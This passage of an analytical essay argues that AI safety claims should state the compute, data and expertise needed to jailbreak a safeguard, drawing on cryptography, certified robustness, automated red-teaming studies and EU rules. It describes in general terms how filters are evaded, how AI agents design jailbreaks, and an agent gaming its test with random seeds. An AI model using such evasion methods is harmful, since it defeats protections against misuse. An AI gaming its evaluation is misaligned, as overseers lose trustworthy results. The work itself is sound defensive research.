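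|---|---|---|
| Reduction to a hard problem | Common for public-key systems | Some watermarks, but for being undetectable, not for surviving removal |
| Years of open attack | Over two decades for AES | A few years at most, and companies often keep their filters secret |
| Safety margin | Three of AES-128's ten rounds | No agreed way to measure one |

The margin is informative because researchers can see how the work grows as they attack more of the cipher. Aumasson (2020), in *Too Much Crypto*, lists attacks that take about three million steps for five rounds of AES, 2^80 for six, and 2^99 for seven rounds of AES-128. He considers such results good news for a cipher's designers, because they show that capable people tried to break it and got only part of the way. He thinks the worst sign is no published attack at all, since nobody may have tried. The same concern applies to a new jailbreak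 defence with a 0% attack success rate and no outside tests.

People can still disagree about how large a margin is enough. Aumasson argues that AES could safely use fewer rounds, while the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recommended in 2009 raising AES-128 to 16 rounds.

The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to report the attack cost with no filters, then with one, then with all of them. But nobody has established that each added filter raises the attack cost, as each added round of AES does, and one trick might get past all the filters at once.

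A scheme that has survived for years can still be broken. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) describes an attack that broke SIKE, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys that was based on a 2011 proposal. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its selection process on 5 July 2022, and Castryck and Decru published their attack at the end of that month.

Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the attack broke the version of SIKE meant to be as strong as AES-128 in less than an hour, and the version meant to match AES-256 in about 20 hours. A processor core that does three billion operations per second does about 2^43 operations in an hour, whereas a key search on AES-128 takes up to 2^128 steps. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller version, which the attack broke in less than five minutes. By Schechter's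 reasoning about rewards, the unclaimed prize had suggested that breaking this smaller version would cost at least $50,000.

Shared-key ciphers such as AES have a better record. Aumasson writes that attackers have almost never compromised a system by breaking a modern cipher of this kind, but he limits this claim to simple designs and acknowledges "spectacular failures" among more sophisticated ones. A large language model with several filters is not a simple design, so the ciphers' record may not apply to it.

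Cryptographic proofs can also show the limits of a safeguard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed, fairly large amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The model has time to solve it and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't detect the instruction. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that reads only the prompt and runs much faster than the model can catch every attack of this kind.

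The theorem proves that some model is vulnerable in this way, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots are. It sets a minimum on the defender's computation, since a filter that reads only prompts may need nearly as much computation as the model. A company can still check the model's answer.

### Certified robustness

In machine learning, a robustness certificate proves that no change to an input, up to a stated size, will alter a classifier's decision. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label as the decision. If that label leads by a large enough margin, no small change to the original image could alter the result. The proof holds whatever the attacker's budget, even against methods nobody has invented yet, and no amount of attack testing can provide that guarantee.

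The guarantee covers only changes up to the stated size. Ghiasi and colleagues made larger changes that still looked natural, such as smoothly darkening parts of a picture. The classifier gave the altered pictures wrong labels and issued certificates for them. The certificates were technically correct, because small changes to the altered pictures would not have changed the wrong labels.

Ghiasi and colleagues write that, on average, the certificates for altered images covered larger changes than those for ordinary images. Their results support this in five of seven settings. In the other two, both with large photographs and strong noise, the certificates for altered images were clearly weaker, so a suspicious user might have noticed the difference. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) found that attackers can also use certificates to guide their attacks. One such attack found the smallest successful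 changes 74% more often than comparable attacks did.

Certificates for language models have further problems. The defence SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. Its original guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on an older Llama model and found that the success rate of the gradient attack GCG declined gradually instead. With *k* changed characters, it was about

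0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

The attack success rate falls below 5% when six characters are changed, but never below 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the old assumption with one that allows a small success rate, which they estimate from measurements like these. The new guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on attacks that somebody has already run, so it is in effect a claim of safety against those attacks. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who searched for a jailbreak that survives changed characters could make the measurements obsolete.

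A proof with no such assumption would still measure attack cost in the wrong unit. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies how many tokens an attacker can edit without changing a classifier's decision. That number would indicate the attacker's effort only if each edit added to it, and rewriting fifty words takes a jailbreaker hardly more effort than rewriting five. Certificates are more useful where something else limits how much the attacker can edit, for example when an outsider can change only one short field in a form that an AI agent reads.

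### Why attack costs fall

A safeguard's attack cost is the compute, data and expertise needed for the least demanding known attack, so if the safeguard doesn't change, new attacks can lower its attack cost but not raise it.

Cheaper computing is probably the least important reason that a measured attack cost for an AI safeguard goes out of date. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, as Lenstra and Verheul assumed for cryptography, a given computation costs a tenth as much after five years. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would then cost $10 instead of $100, which would make little difference.

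Published tools matter more because they let everyone else skip the development work. But the largest change may come from AI systems that supply the expertise. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. They first retrained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so the models would agree to attack. These models used four published jailbreak methods, with up to 25 tries for each of 50 HarmBench requests.

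The attackers' success rose almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues summarise the typical pattern with a formula:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79

Here logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). For a target that scores 60%, the formula predicts a success rate of 10% for an attacker that scores 40%, and 31% for one that also scores 60%. The success rate against an unchanged target could therefore triple because someone else released a better open model.

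By the same formula, human attacks should succeed less often as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. The predicted success rate is 31% against a model with the same score and 11% against one that scores 95%.

The prediction about better attackers has more support than the one about harder targets. Kurakin and colleagues' comparison of Gemini attackers agrees with the first. But in the UK AI Security Institute's contest, models' science scores explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Panfilov and colleagues report a much closer fit, 83%, after excluding four early Llama models that were far more robust than their scores predicted. The researchers suspect that these four had unusually strong safety training, so a developer can apparently delay successful attacks with such training.

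### AI systems that invent attacks

The models in the pairings used attack methods that people had designed. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that design the methods themselves. An agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received over 30 published gradient attacks and their results. It wrote a new attack program, tested it within a fixed compute limit, studied the result and repeated the process about 100 times.

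The best new attack got 80% of 40 dangerous requests past an OpenAI safety filter with 20 billion parameters, compared with 47.5% for the best published attack. The researchers picked the best version by its score on those same 40 requests, which probably inflates the result somewhat, but a separate run reached 75%. A second set of attacks, developed on unrelated models with a meaningless task, succeeded on all 50 tests against the large version of MetaSecAlign, a defence against planted instructions. The best earlier method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning.

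Development took little computing power. Each trial against the filter had a limit of 10^15 operations, so 100 trials come to about 10^17, or 17 minutes on a GPU that does 10^14 operations per second. A finished attack could use three times as much on a single request. These figures leave out the researchers' time and the fees for running Claude.

The agents still depended heavily on human work. They mostly recombined published ideas, and Claude did much worse when it started with only one published attack. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game the test, for instance by trying many random seeds. The attacks also require a copy of the target model. But *Claudini* published its attacks and code, so later attackers can start from those. It argues that any new defence should withstand AI-designed attacks before anyone believes the claims made for it.

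Agents can also do this with only the access a paying customer has. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites the code for its attack strategy after seeing how a model responds, without training any model. On models it had not used during development, its success rate was 17 percentage points higher than the strongest of eight published methods.

Comparisons between automated and manual work give a rough idea of how much automation saves. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But the participants who automated their attacks may also have been more skilled. The same paper cites a benchmark of 70 challenges, where leading models solved up to 61% and were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on some difficult ones. If savings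 that large carried over to jailbreaks, the attack in the earlier example would cost a small amount in tokens instead of six weeks of a consultant's wages.

### When attack costs rise

A company that hosts its model can raise the attack cost by changing the safeguard, but the increase may be uneven across domains. Timm and colleagues found universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5's predecessor but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, including explosives, they found about as many as before or more. A claim that the update "fixed" the model's jailbreaks would have been true only for biology.

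Patches also vary in how much of an attacker's work they undo. Blocking only the exact wording of a popular jailbreak undoes little, because the underlying trick often still works in new words, whereas blocking the trick itself forces someone to repeat the development work. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement, with several layers of defence.

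The publisher of an open-weight model can't patch the copies people have already downloaded, so the compute, data and expertise needed to remove their safeguards can only fall as new attacks appear. The same is true of text and images that already carry an old watermark.

### Expiry dates and re-testing

Because costs change, a claim about attack cost needs a date and a way to decide when it is too old. If the measured cost is *C*, the lowest acceptable cost is *R*, and the cost halves every *h* months, the claim expires after

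*h* × log2(*C*/*R*) months.

For example, if the cheapest known attack costs $16,000 and the developer considers anything under $1,000 too cheap, the cost can halve four times. The claim would last two years if the cost halved every six months, but only one year if it halved every three.

Nobody has a reliable value of *h* for AI safeguards. To measure it, testers would have to attack the same version of a system every few months with the newest tools, and count development and running costs the same way each time. Companies would need to keep old versions of their models and filters available. Repeating last year's attack would miss the improvements that *h* is supposed to measure.

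Even a good estimate of *h* would cover only gradual decline. SIKE's security did not halve at regular intervals before it collapsed, and NIST's latest retirement dates lasted only weeks before it promised earlier ones. An expiry date therefore needs to come with events that trigger a new test sooner:

- The developer changes the model or its safeguards. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major model release.
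- Somebody publishes an attack that costs less than the one in the claim.
- A much stronger open model appears, which Panfilov and colleagues recommend as a reason to re-test systems already in use.

A developer would need to define "much stronger" with a number. Panfilov and colleagues' formula predicts that an attacker with a 10% success rate would reach 20% if its MMLU-Pro score rose from 40% to about 52%. The developer could re-test whenever the predicted rate doubles. The formula is based on 2025 models and four attack methods, so somebody would have to update it too.

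The claim would also have to identify the exact versions of the model and safeguards, the attack that set the cost, and the AI tools the testers used. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether one of these events had happened.

When a claim expires, a company that hosts its model can patch the safeguard or restrict access. For an open-weight model, the publisher has to decide before release how long the safeguard needs to last.

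## The argument for reporting attack cost, premise by premise

A claim can only expire if it states a cost that later attacks might undercut, and most safety claims state none. The argument that they should has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody can break every current safeguard at some cost.
2. Attackers differ in how much they can spend, and the difference affects how much harm they do.
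3. Testers can estimate the cost well enough for the estimate to be useful.
4. People who know the cost make better decisions.
5. Safety claims should therefore state it.

The first premise is nearly right as it stands. The other three hold only under certain conditions, and a good safety claim has to give those conditions along with the compute, data and expertise an attacker needs.

### Does every safeguard have a price?

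A few safeguards have survived everything researchers tried, including the filter written in ordinary program code. AI agents that settle their plan in advance also resist most planted instructions. Both designs suit only narrow tasks. Their developers do better to state exactly what the design rules out than to estimate the compute, data and expertise needed to break it.

Skilled attackers have broken most of the refusal training, AI filters, unlearning and watermarks that they tested thoroughly. Nasr and colleagues point out that when such attackers fail, this does not prove the defence is robust. Enough compute, data and expertise may still break it, but the amount needed is unknown.

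Nasr and colleagues also doubt that it is worth measuring the compute an attack needs when the amount is small. They don't count a few days of GPU time as real hardness, and give the example of a defence that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in 24 hours. If the cluster has 100 GPUs, that is 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost $7,200 at $3 each. If each GPU does 10^14 operations per second, the cluster would do about 8.6 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 2^70. A key search on a 128-bit cipher takes up to 2^128 steps, about 4 × 10^17 times as many. Trying every key of an 80-bit cipher, which NIST no longer approves, would take the cluster nearly four years.

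So nobody should describe such a defence in the language of encryption. But $7,200 is more than many people would pay for one harmful answer, and Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to deter realistic attackers instead of seeking perfect robustness. They argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs the attacker less than the result is worth to them. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for filters, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers even though more skilled attackers get through.

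A researcher who wants to know whether a method solves the problem can treat it as a failure if an attacker can break it for $7,200, but a company that has to decide which attackers its chatbot will stop needs the figure itself. Reporting the figure serves both, provided the report also makes clear whether the attacker pays it once or for every answer.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

The second premise has a problem that no single developer can fix. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who fail with one model could "shop around" for another. They estimate that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs $102 on Grok 4.5 and at least $14,200 on Claude Fable 5. If both models were equally good at chemistry, an attacker would use Grok, and raising the cost on Claude tenfold would not stop the attack.

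FAR.AI's own method shows how easily one model can substitute for another. The organisation used a jailbroken version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its tests, and the answers it based its grading on.

A high attack cost therefore keeps from attackers only the help they can't get more easily from another model. That may be a lot if the model is well ahead of its rivals, but it is close to nothing if a model with weak safeguards is just as good. So the safety claim should name the easiest alternative, as OpenAI did when it compared its altered gpt-oss with other open models.

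Publishing attack costs could also help raise the minimum level of safeguards, since customers and regulators could see which company's are weakest. Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard for this purpose. It requires reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the covered kinds reliably gets help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, so a model can meet it without being secure. A model that fails it lacks protections that other companies already use.

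Another objection to the second premise is that the gravest harm may come from the attackers with the most money, whom a price of a few thousand dollars won't stop. Suppose that, with a model's help, lone amateurs would cause an average of $10 million in damage a year and a state-backed group $90 million. A safeguard that stops every amateur but not the group would prevent 10% of the damage. If the figures were reversed, it would prevent 90%. The attack cost is the same in both cases, so estimating the safeguard's benefit also requires estimating how much of the damage each type of attacker would cause.

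Defenders of the premise can answer that a rich attacker needs a chatbot less, because a state can hire its own biologists. This answer is more convincing for weapons than for hacking, where a model can save even an expert time. Timm and colleagues cite lone attackers who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and states that used them in cyberattacks.

### What the attacker pays after the jailbreak

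Breaking the safeguard may be a small part of an attacker's expenses. If someone needs $20,000 of laboratory equipment to use an answer, a $300 jailbreak adds 1.5% to the bill. For someone who wants to send a threatening message, the $300 might be the only real expense, and it might be enough to put most people off.

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, bring this later stage into safety testing. They define

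expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harm, given the model's answer

They measure the probability only indirectly, by assuming that it falls as "execution cost" rises. A language model scored this cost from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult) according to the expertise, equipment, time and lawbreaking involved, and people checked a sample of the scores.

Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations averaged only 1.35 and 1.13 on execution cost, a score for how hard a request is to carry out. Scores in four common benchmarks were about 1.5 times as high on average. Models also tend to refuse the difficult harms more firmly. Among requests in the middle of the severity scale, the easiest to carry out succeeded 34.4% of the time with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and the hardest never did. A low average success rate on a benchmark may therefore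 come partly from requests that few people make and even fewer could carry out.

Multiplying the scores has the same weakness as adding points in Common Criteria, because nobody has shown that severity 4 is twice as bad as severity 2. A harm of severity 5 with a 1% chance of execution scores 0.05, and one of severity 2 with a 50% chance scores 1, so the milder harm looks 20 times as important. But if each severity level were ten times as bad as the one below, the severe harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the mild one, and its expected harm would be 20 times as large. This problem affects rankings across severity levels, but not the comparison of refusals at a single level.

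A claim should also keep execution cost separate from attack cost, because a developer can raise the attack cost with a better filter but has no control over the price of laboratory equipment.

### False precision

Critics of the third premise can point to FAR.AI's leaderboard, where a hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24, $206 or $954 depending on the method. These figures also assume how certain the attacker wants to be. When Timm and colleagues varied the required certainty, the number of tests for a promising jailbreak ranged from 21 to 441, compared with the usual 103, and the estimated cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of tests. A cautious attacker could pay about 20 times as much as a careless one for the same jailbreak.

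The problem remains when the prices are grouped into broad bands. Timm and colleagues label a safeguard "Weak" below $500, "Moderate" up to $5,000 and "Strong" above that. They found universal jailbreaks for eight combinations of model and domain, and all eight labels move up one band if the attacker skips the quick first test. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's protection against hacking requests goes from Moderate to Strong, even though the model and the jailbreaks are the same.

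On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold error covers more than 40% of the range of FAR.AI's average prices, which run from $58 to the $14,200 floor, a factor of about 245, or just under 8 bits. The same error would hardly matter in cryptography, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 bits and the security levels in NIST's table are at least 16 bits apart.

Timm and colleagues say that, for an attacker without FAR.AI's tools, the estimates give a meaningful comparison of difficulty but not an absolute cost. A reader can use such a result to choose between suppliers, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular criminal has the resources for the attack.

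Leaving out the attack cost doesn't avoid the uncertainty either. Every attack success rate depends on the number of tries, so a paper that reports only the rate omits a budget that its result depends on. Luo and Han consider a matched query limit realistic as well as fair, because a real attacker pays for queries and risks detection with each one.

Testers can directly count much of what they would report, such as the hours they worked, the queries they sent and the fees they paid. Converting these counts into a single price for a different attacker introduces uncertainty. A developer can publish the exact counts and round the price to the nearest power of ten, such as "about $100", so that it doesn't look more certain than it is.

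### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Even an accurate attack cost may not be enough to make a decision. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a developer also needs a threshold, which has to be based on some estimate of risk. The Institute worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on a way to produce one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this example, the company has to show that the assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm.

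The case covers a "novice" attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt means more than two weeks of work towards the harm. Threat experts write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get answers to them, and the company records how many requests each red-teamer has succeeded with after each hour of work. An answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards.

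Account bans would interrupt these tests, so the company measures the delay they cause separately. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Red-teamers in the main test keep their accounts, but the company adds that delay to their time each time a ban would have occurred.

The next step turns time into risk. If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success causes damage *D*, then

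risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who gives up after time *t*, averaged over how long novices are willing to keep going. Experts estimate *p* twice, once with no assistant and once with an assistant that has no safeguards. For the real assistant, the company shifts the second curve by the time lost to the safeguards:

*p*(with safeguards, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, *r*/*Q*)

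Here *r* is the number of requests made so far, *Q* is how many a novice would make per day without obstacles, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading safeguards for that many requests. The added risk, or "uplift", is the risk with the real assistant minus the risk with none. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the wrong curve, but its definitions make the intended one clear.)

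Suppose that evading the safeguards doubles the time everything takes. Two months of work then gets a novice as far as one month would have without safeguards. With invented figures for 100 attempts a year, the calculation looks like this:

| Novice gives up after | Attempts a year | Chance with no assistant | Chance without safeguards | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
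| 2 months | 30 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.035 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Safeguards reduce the number of successes the assistant adds from 0.375 a year to 0.045, or about one every 22 years. Doubling the attacker's time removes 88% of the added risk because most novices give up before finishing the extra work. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the added risk falls from $375 million a year to $45 million, and the company can compare the $45 million with its threshold.

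The doubling assumes that a novice has to work around the safeguards throughout the attempt. A universal jailbreak is so serious because it removes this need. If a novice can find one technique in seven hours that gets the model to answer every question, *E*(*r*) rises to seven hours and stays there. An attempt that lasts months then loses only about one working day, and the expected number of successes returns almost to 0.41. The hypothetical company therefore retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so that a novice has to keep finding new ones.

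Failed attacks don't establish a minimum cost, which is a problem for all attack testing, and the safety case addresses this too. Clymer and his co-authors argue that red-teamers are more skilled than the novices the claim covers and have at least the same resources, so a novice working alone would need at least as long. They don't try to rule out better attacks in general. Their argument also depends on how the red-teamers are paid. The red-teamers are contractors who earn a bonus for increasing the estimated risk and own no shares in the company, and the company drops those who do much worse than the others.

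This argument fails as soon as a skilled outsider publishes a jailbreak, because novices can then use a method they couldn't have invented. The company therefore keeps testing after release. Its red team searches social media and black markets as a novice could, and the company buys jailbreaks whose price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is about to cross the threshold, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices who had just started still needed time to finish. One month would be too slow for a harm that takes only days to carry out.

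Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and small changes to those inputs can greatly change the result. If 10 of the 100 novices in the example gave up after one month and 60 after four, instead of 60 after one month and 10 after four, the added risk with safeguards would be 0.195 successes a year, more than four times as high, with the same red-team results. The formula can also give a novice with a heavily protected assistant a lower chance of success than one with no assistant, although the novice could simply stop using it. A careful company would use whichever chance is higher.

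So the example supports the fourth premise only in part. An attack cost can change a decision, but the decision also depends on how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage they do. Red-teamers can't measure any of these. The method is still better than having a committee judge whether seven hours is a long time, because anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the result changes.

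### Could a published price do harm?

Publishing attack costs might help attackers. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* found an efficient order for trying known jailbreaks and concedes that this "may also reduce the cost of misuse". An attacker can also use a table that ranks models by attack cost to choose which one to attack first, even if the table contains no prompts.

How much the ranking helps an attacker depends on what they could have learned without it. Someone with a collection of jailbreaks could try a few on each model and soon find out which one is vulnerable. A beginner gains more from the ranking, but still has to find a jailbreak. FAR.AI left operational details out of its public report and gave the companies the full version beforehand, so the companies had a chance to fix the weaknesses. The publisher of an open-weight model has that chance only before releasing the model.

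Nasr and colleagues defend publishing their attacks on the ground that secrecy would be more dangerous, since companies would keep using defences that only appear robust. That is a stronger argument for publishing the attack cost than for publishing the attack program, because the cost alone is enough to warn a customer.

A price can also make a weak defence sound strong, as in "withstood $5,000 of expert attack". FAR.AI would label a safeguard that costs slightly more than that to break "Strong". But the novice in the safety case may have almost $30,000, and so could afford to break such a safeguard several times over.

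A reader can see this from the dollar figure but could not make the comparison from the word "Strong" alone. A developer who reports a cost should also name an attacker the safeguard is meant to stop and say how much that attacker could spend, because marketing departments will otherwise choose whichever large number is available.

### What frameworks and EU rules ask for

Developers already describe attackers in some of their risk policies, but often only by skill. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for biology concerns meaningful help for novices. That identifies who might benefit from the model, but does not specify how much time or money a novice would spend getting past its safeguards.

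The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that deals with large-scale risks. It is voluntary and offers companies one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the Commission, it matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

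Companies that sign must write a safety framework. Measure 1.1 requires it to include levels of risk, criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, and a high-level description of the safeguards needed at each level. It does not require an attacker budget, although the chapter does treat resources as relevant. One of its opening principles is that the computing power available when a model runs can affect how well safeguards work.

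The code is more explicit about attackers who might steal a model. Measure 6.1, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), requires companies to state which attackers they want their security to stop. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the list must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. A company could meet this requirement with RAND's attacker classes, which specify staff numbers, times and budgets.

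For misuse, the nearest equivalent is Appendix 3.2's requirement that evaluations of a model's abilities match what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers might have to adjust the computing power, tools, prompts or further training they use. The institute's comparison of developers also mentions flexible token limits in hacking tests and results for five tries per question in tests related to weapons. Both are budgets, so developers have some practice in reporting them, though for tests of a model's abilities rather than its safeguards.

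Neither Measure 6.1 nor Appendix 3.2 gives a number of hours, queries or dollars. One company could assume that its potential misusers are students with free accounts, while another assumes a team with $1 million, and both could report that their tests matched the attacker. Requiring companies to publish the budget their testers assumed, and explain why they chose it, would make this difference visible with only a small change to the code.

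### A complete claim beside a plain one

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot's new safeguards "block all jailbreak attempts on harmful biology requests". The table compares this claim with a complete claim about the same hypothetical tests.

| Part of the claim | Plain version | Complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Answers to harmful biology requests | Detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen, from version 4.1 of the hosted chatbot with version 12 of its filters |
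| Break criterion | Not stated | One technique that answers at least 75 of 100 set requests, with each answer at least three-quarters as useful as an unprotected model's, in the judgement of two biologists |
| Access | Not stated | Chat window and paid developer account; finished text only; account bans switched off; full description of the filters |
| Compute | Not stated | $10,000 in model fees and 500 GPU-hours |
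| Data | Not stated | Public papers and jailbreak collections, but none of the filters' training examples |
| Expertise | Not stated | Six people with at least two years' experience of jailbreaking, for 160 hours each |
| Attacks tried | "All jailbreak attempts" | Handwritten prompts, random combinations of known techniques, automated attacks that adapted to replies, and attacks designed by an AI agent; no theft of the model and no help from employees |
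| Result | 0% attack success | No break in 960 hours; people who search the same way would need at least 320 hours per break on average, at 95% confidence |
| Date | Not stated | 2 to 27 November 2026 |
| Expiry | None | 27 May 2027, or earlier if the model or filters change, somebody publishes a cheaper attack, or a much stronger open model appears |

The 320 hours come from the rule of three, which divides the 960 hours of failed attempts by three. The expiry date assumes that the average could halve every three months and that the company would accept no less than 80 hours. At that rate, 320 hours would fall to 80 in six months. Both assumptions are open to challenge, and a careful company would list them below the table.

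A research group that can't pay six experts for a month can still report how much attack effort a defence withstood. A student who spent two afternoons attacking a new defence can write "one person, eight hours, not broken". Readers will rightly give that claim little weight, but it is honest, and the student already has the information needed to make it. Only claims that a defence takes a lot of resources to break are expensive to support. Qi and colleagues' advice to make narrow claims and test them thoroughly applies here.

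The complete version also lets a reader disagree with the company. A reader worried about the safety case's novice might assume that jailbreaking skill can be hired for $100 an hour, so the novice's $30,000 would buy 300 hours of work. At the highest success rate the tests leave plausible, a break takes 320 hours on average. The novice would then have about a 61% chance of at least one break, even though the average cost of a break, $32,000, is more than the novice has. The reader could reasonably ask for more testing before release, and for a minimum well above 80 hours.
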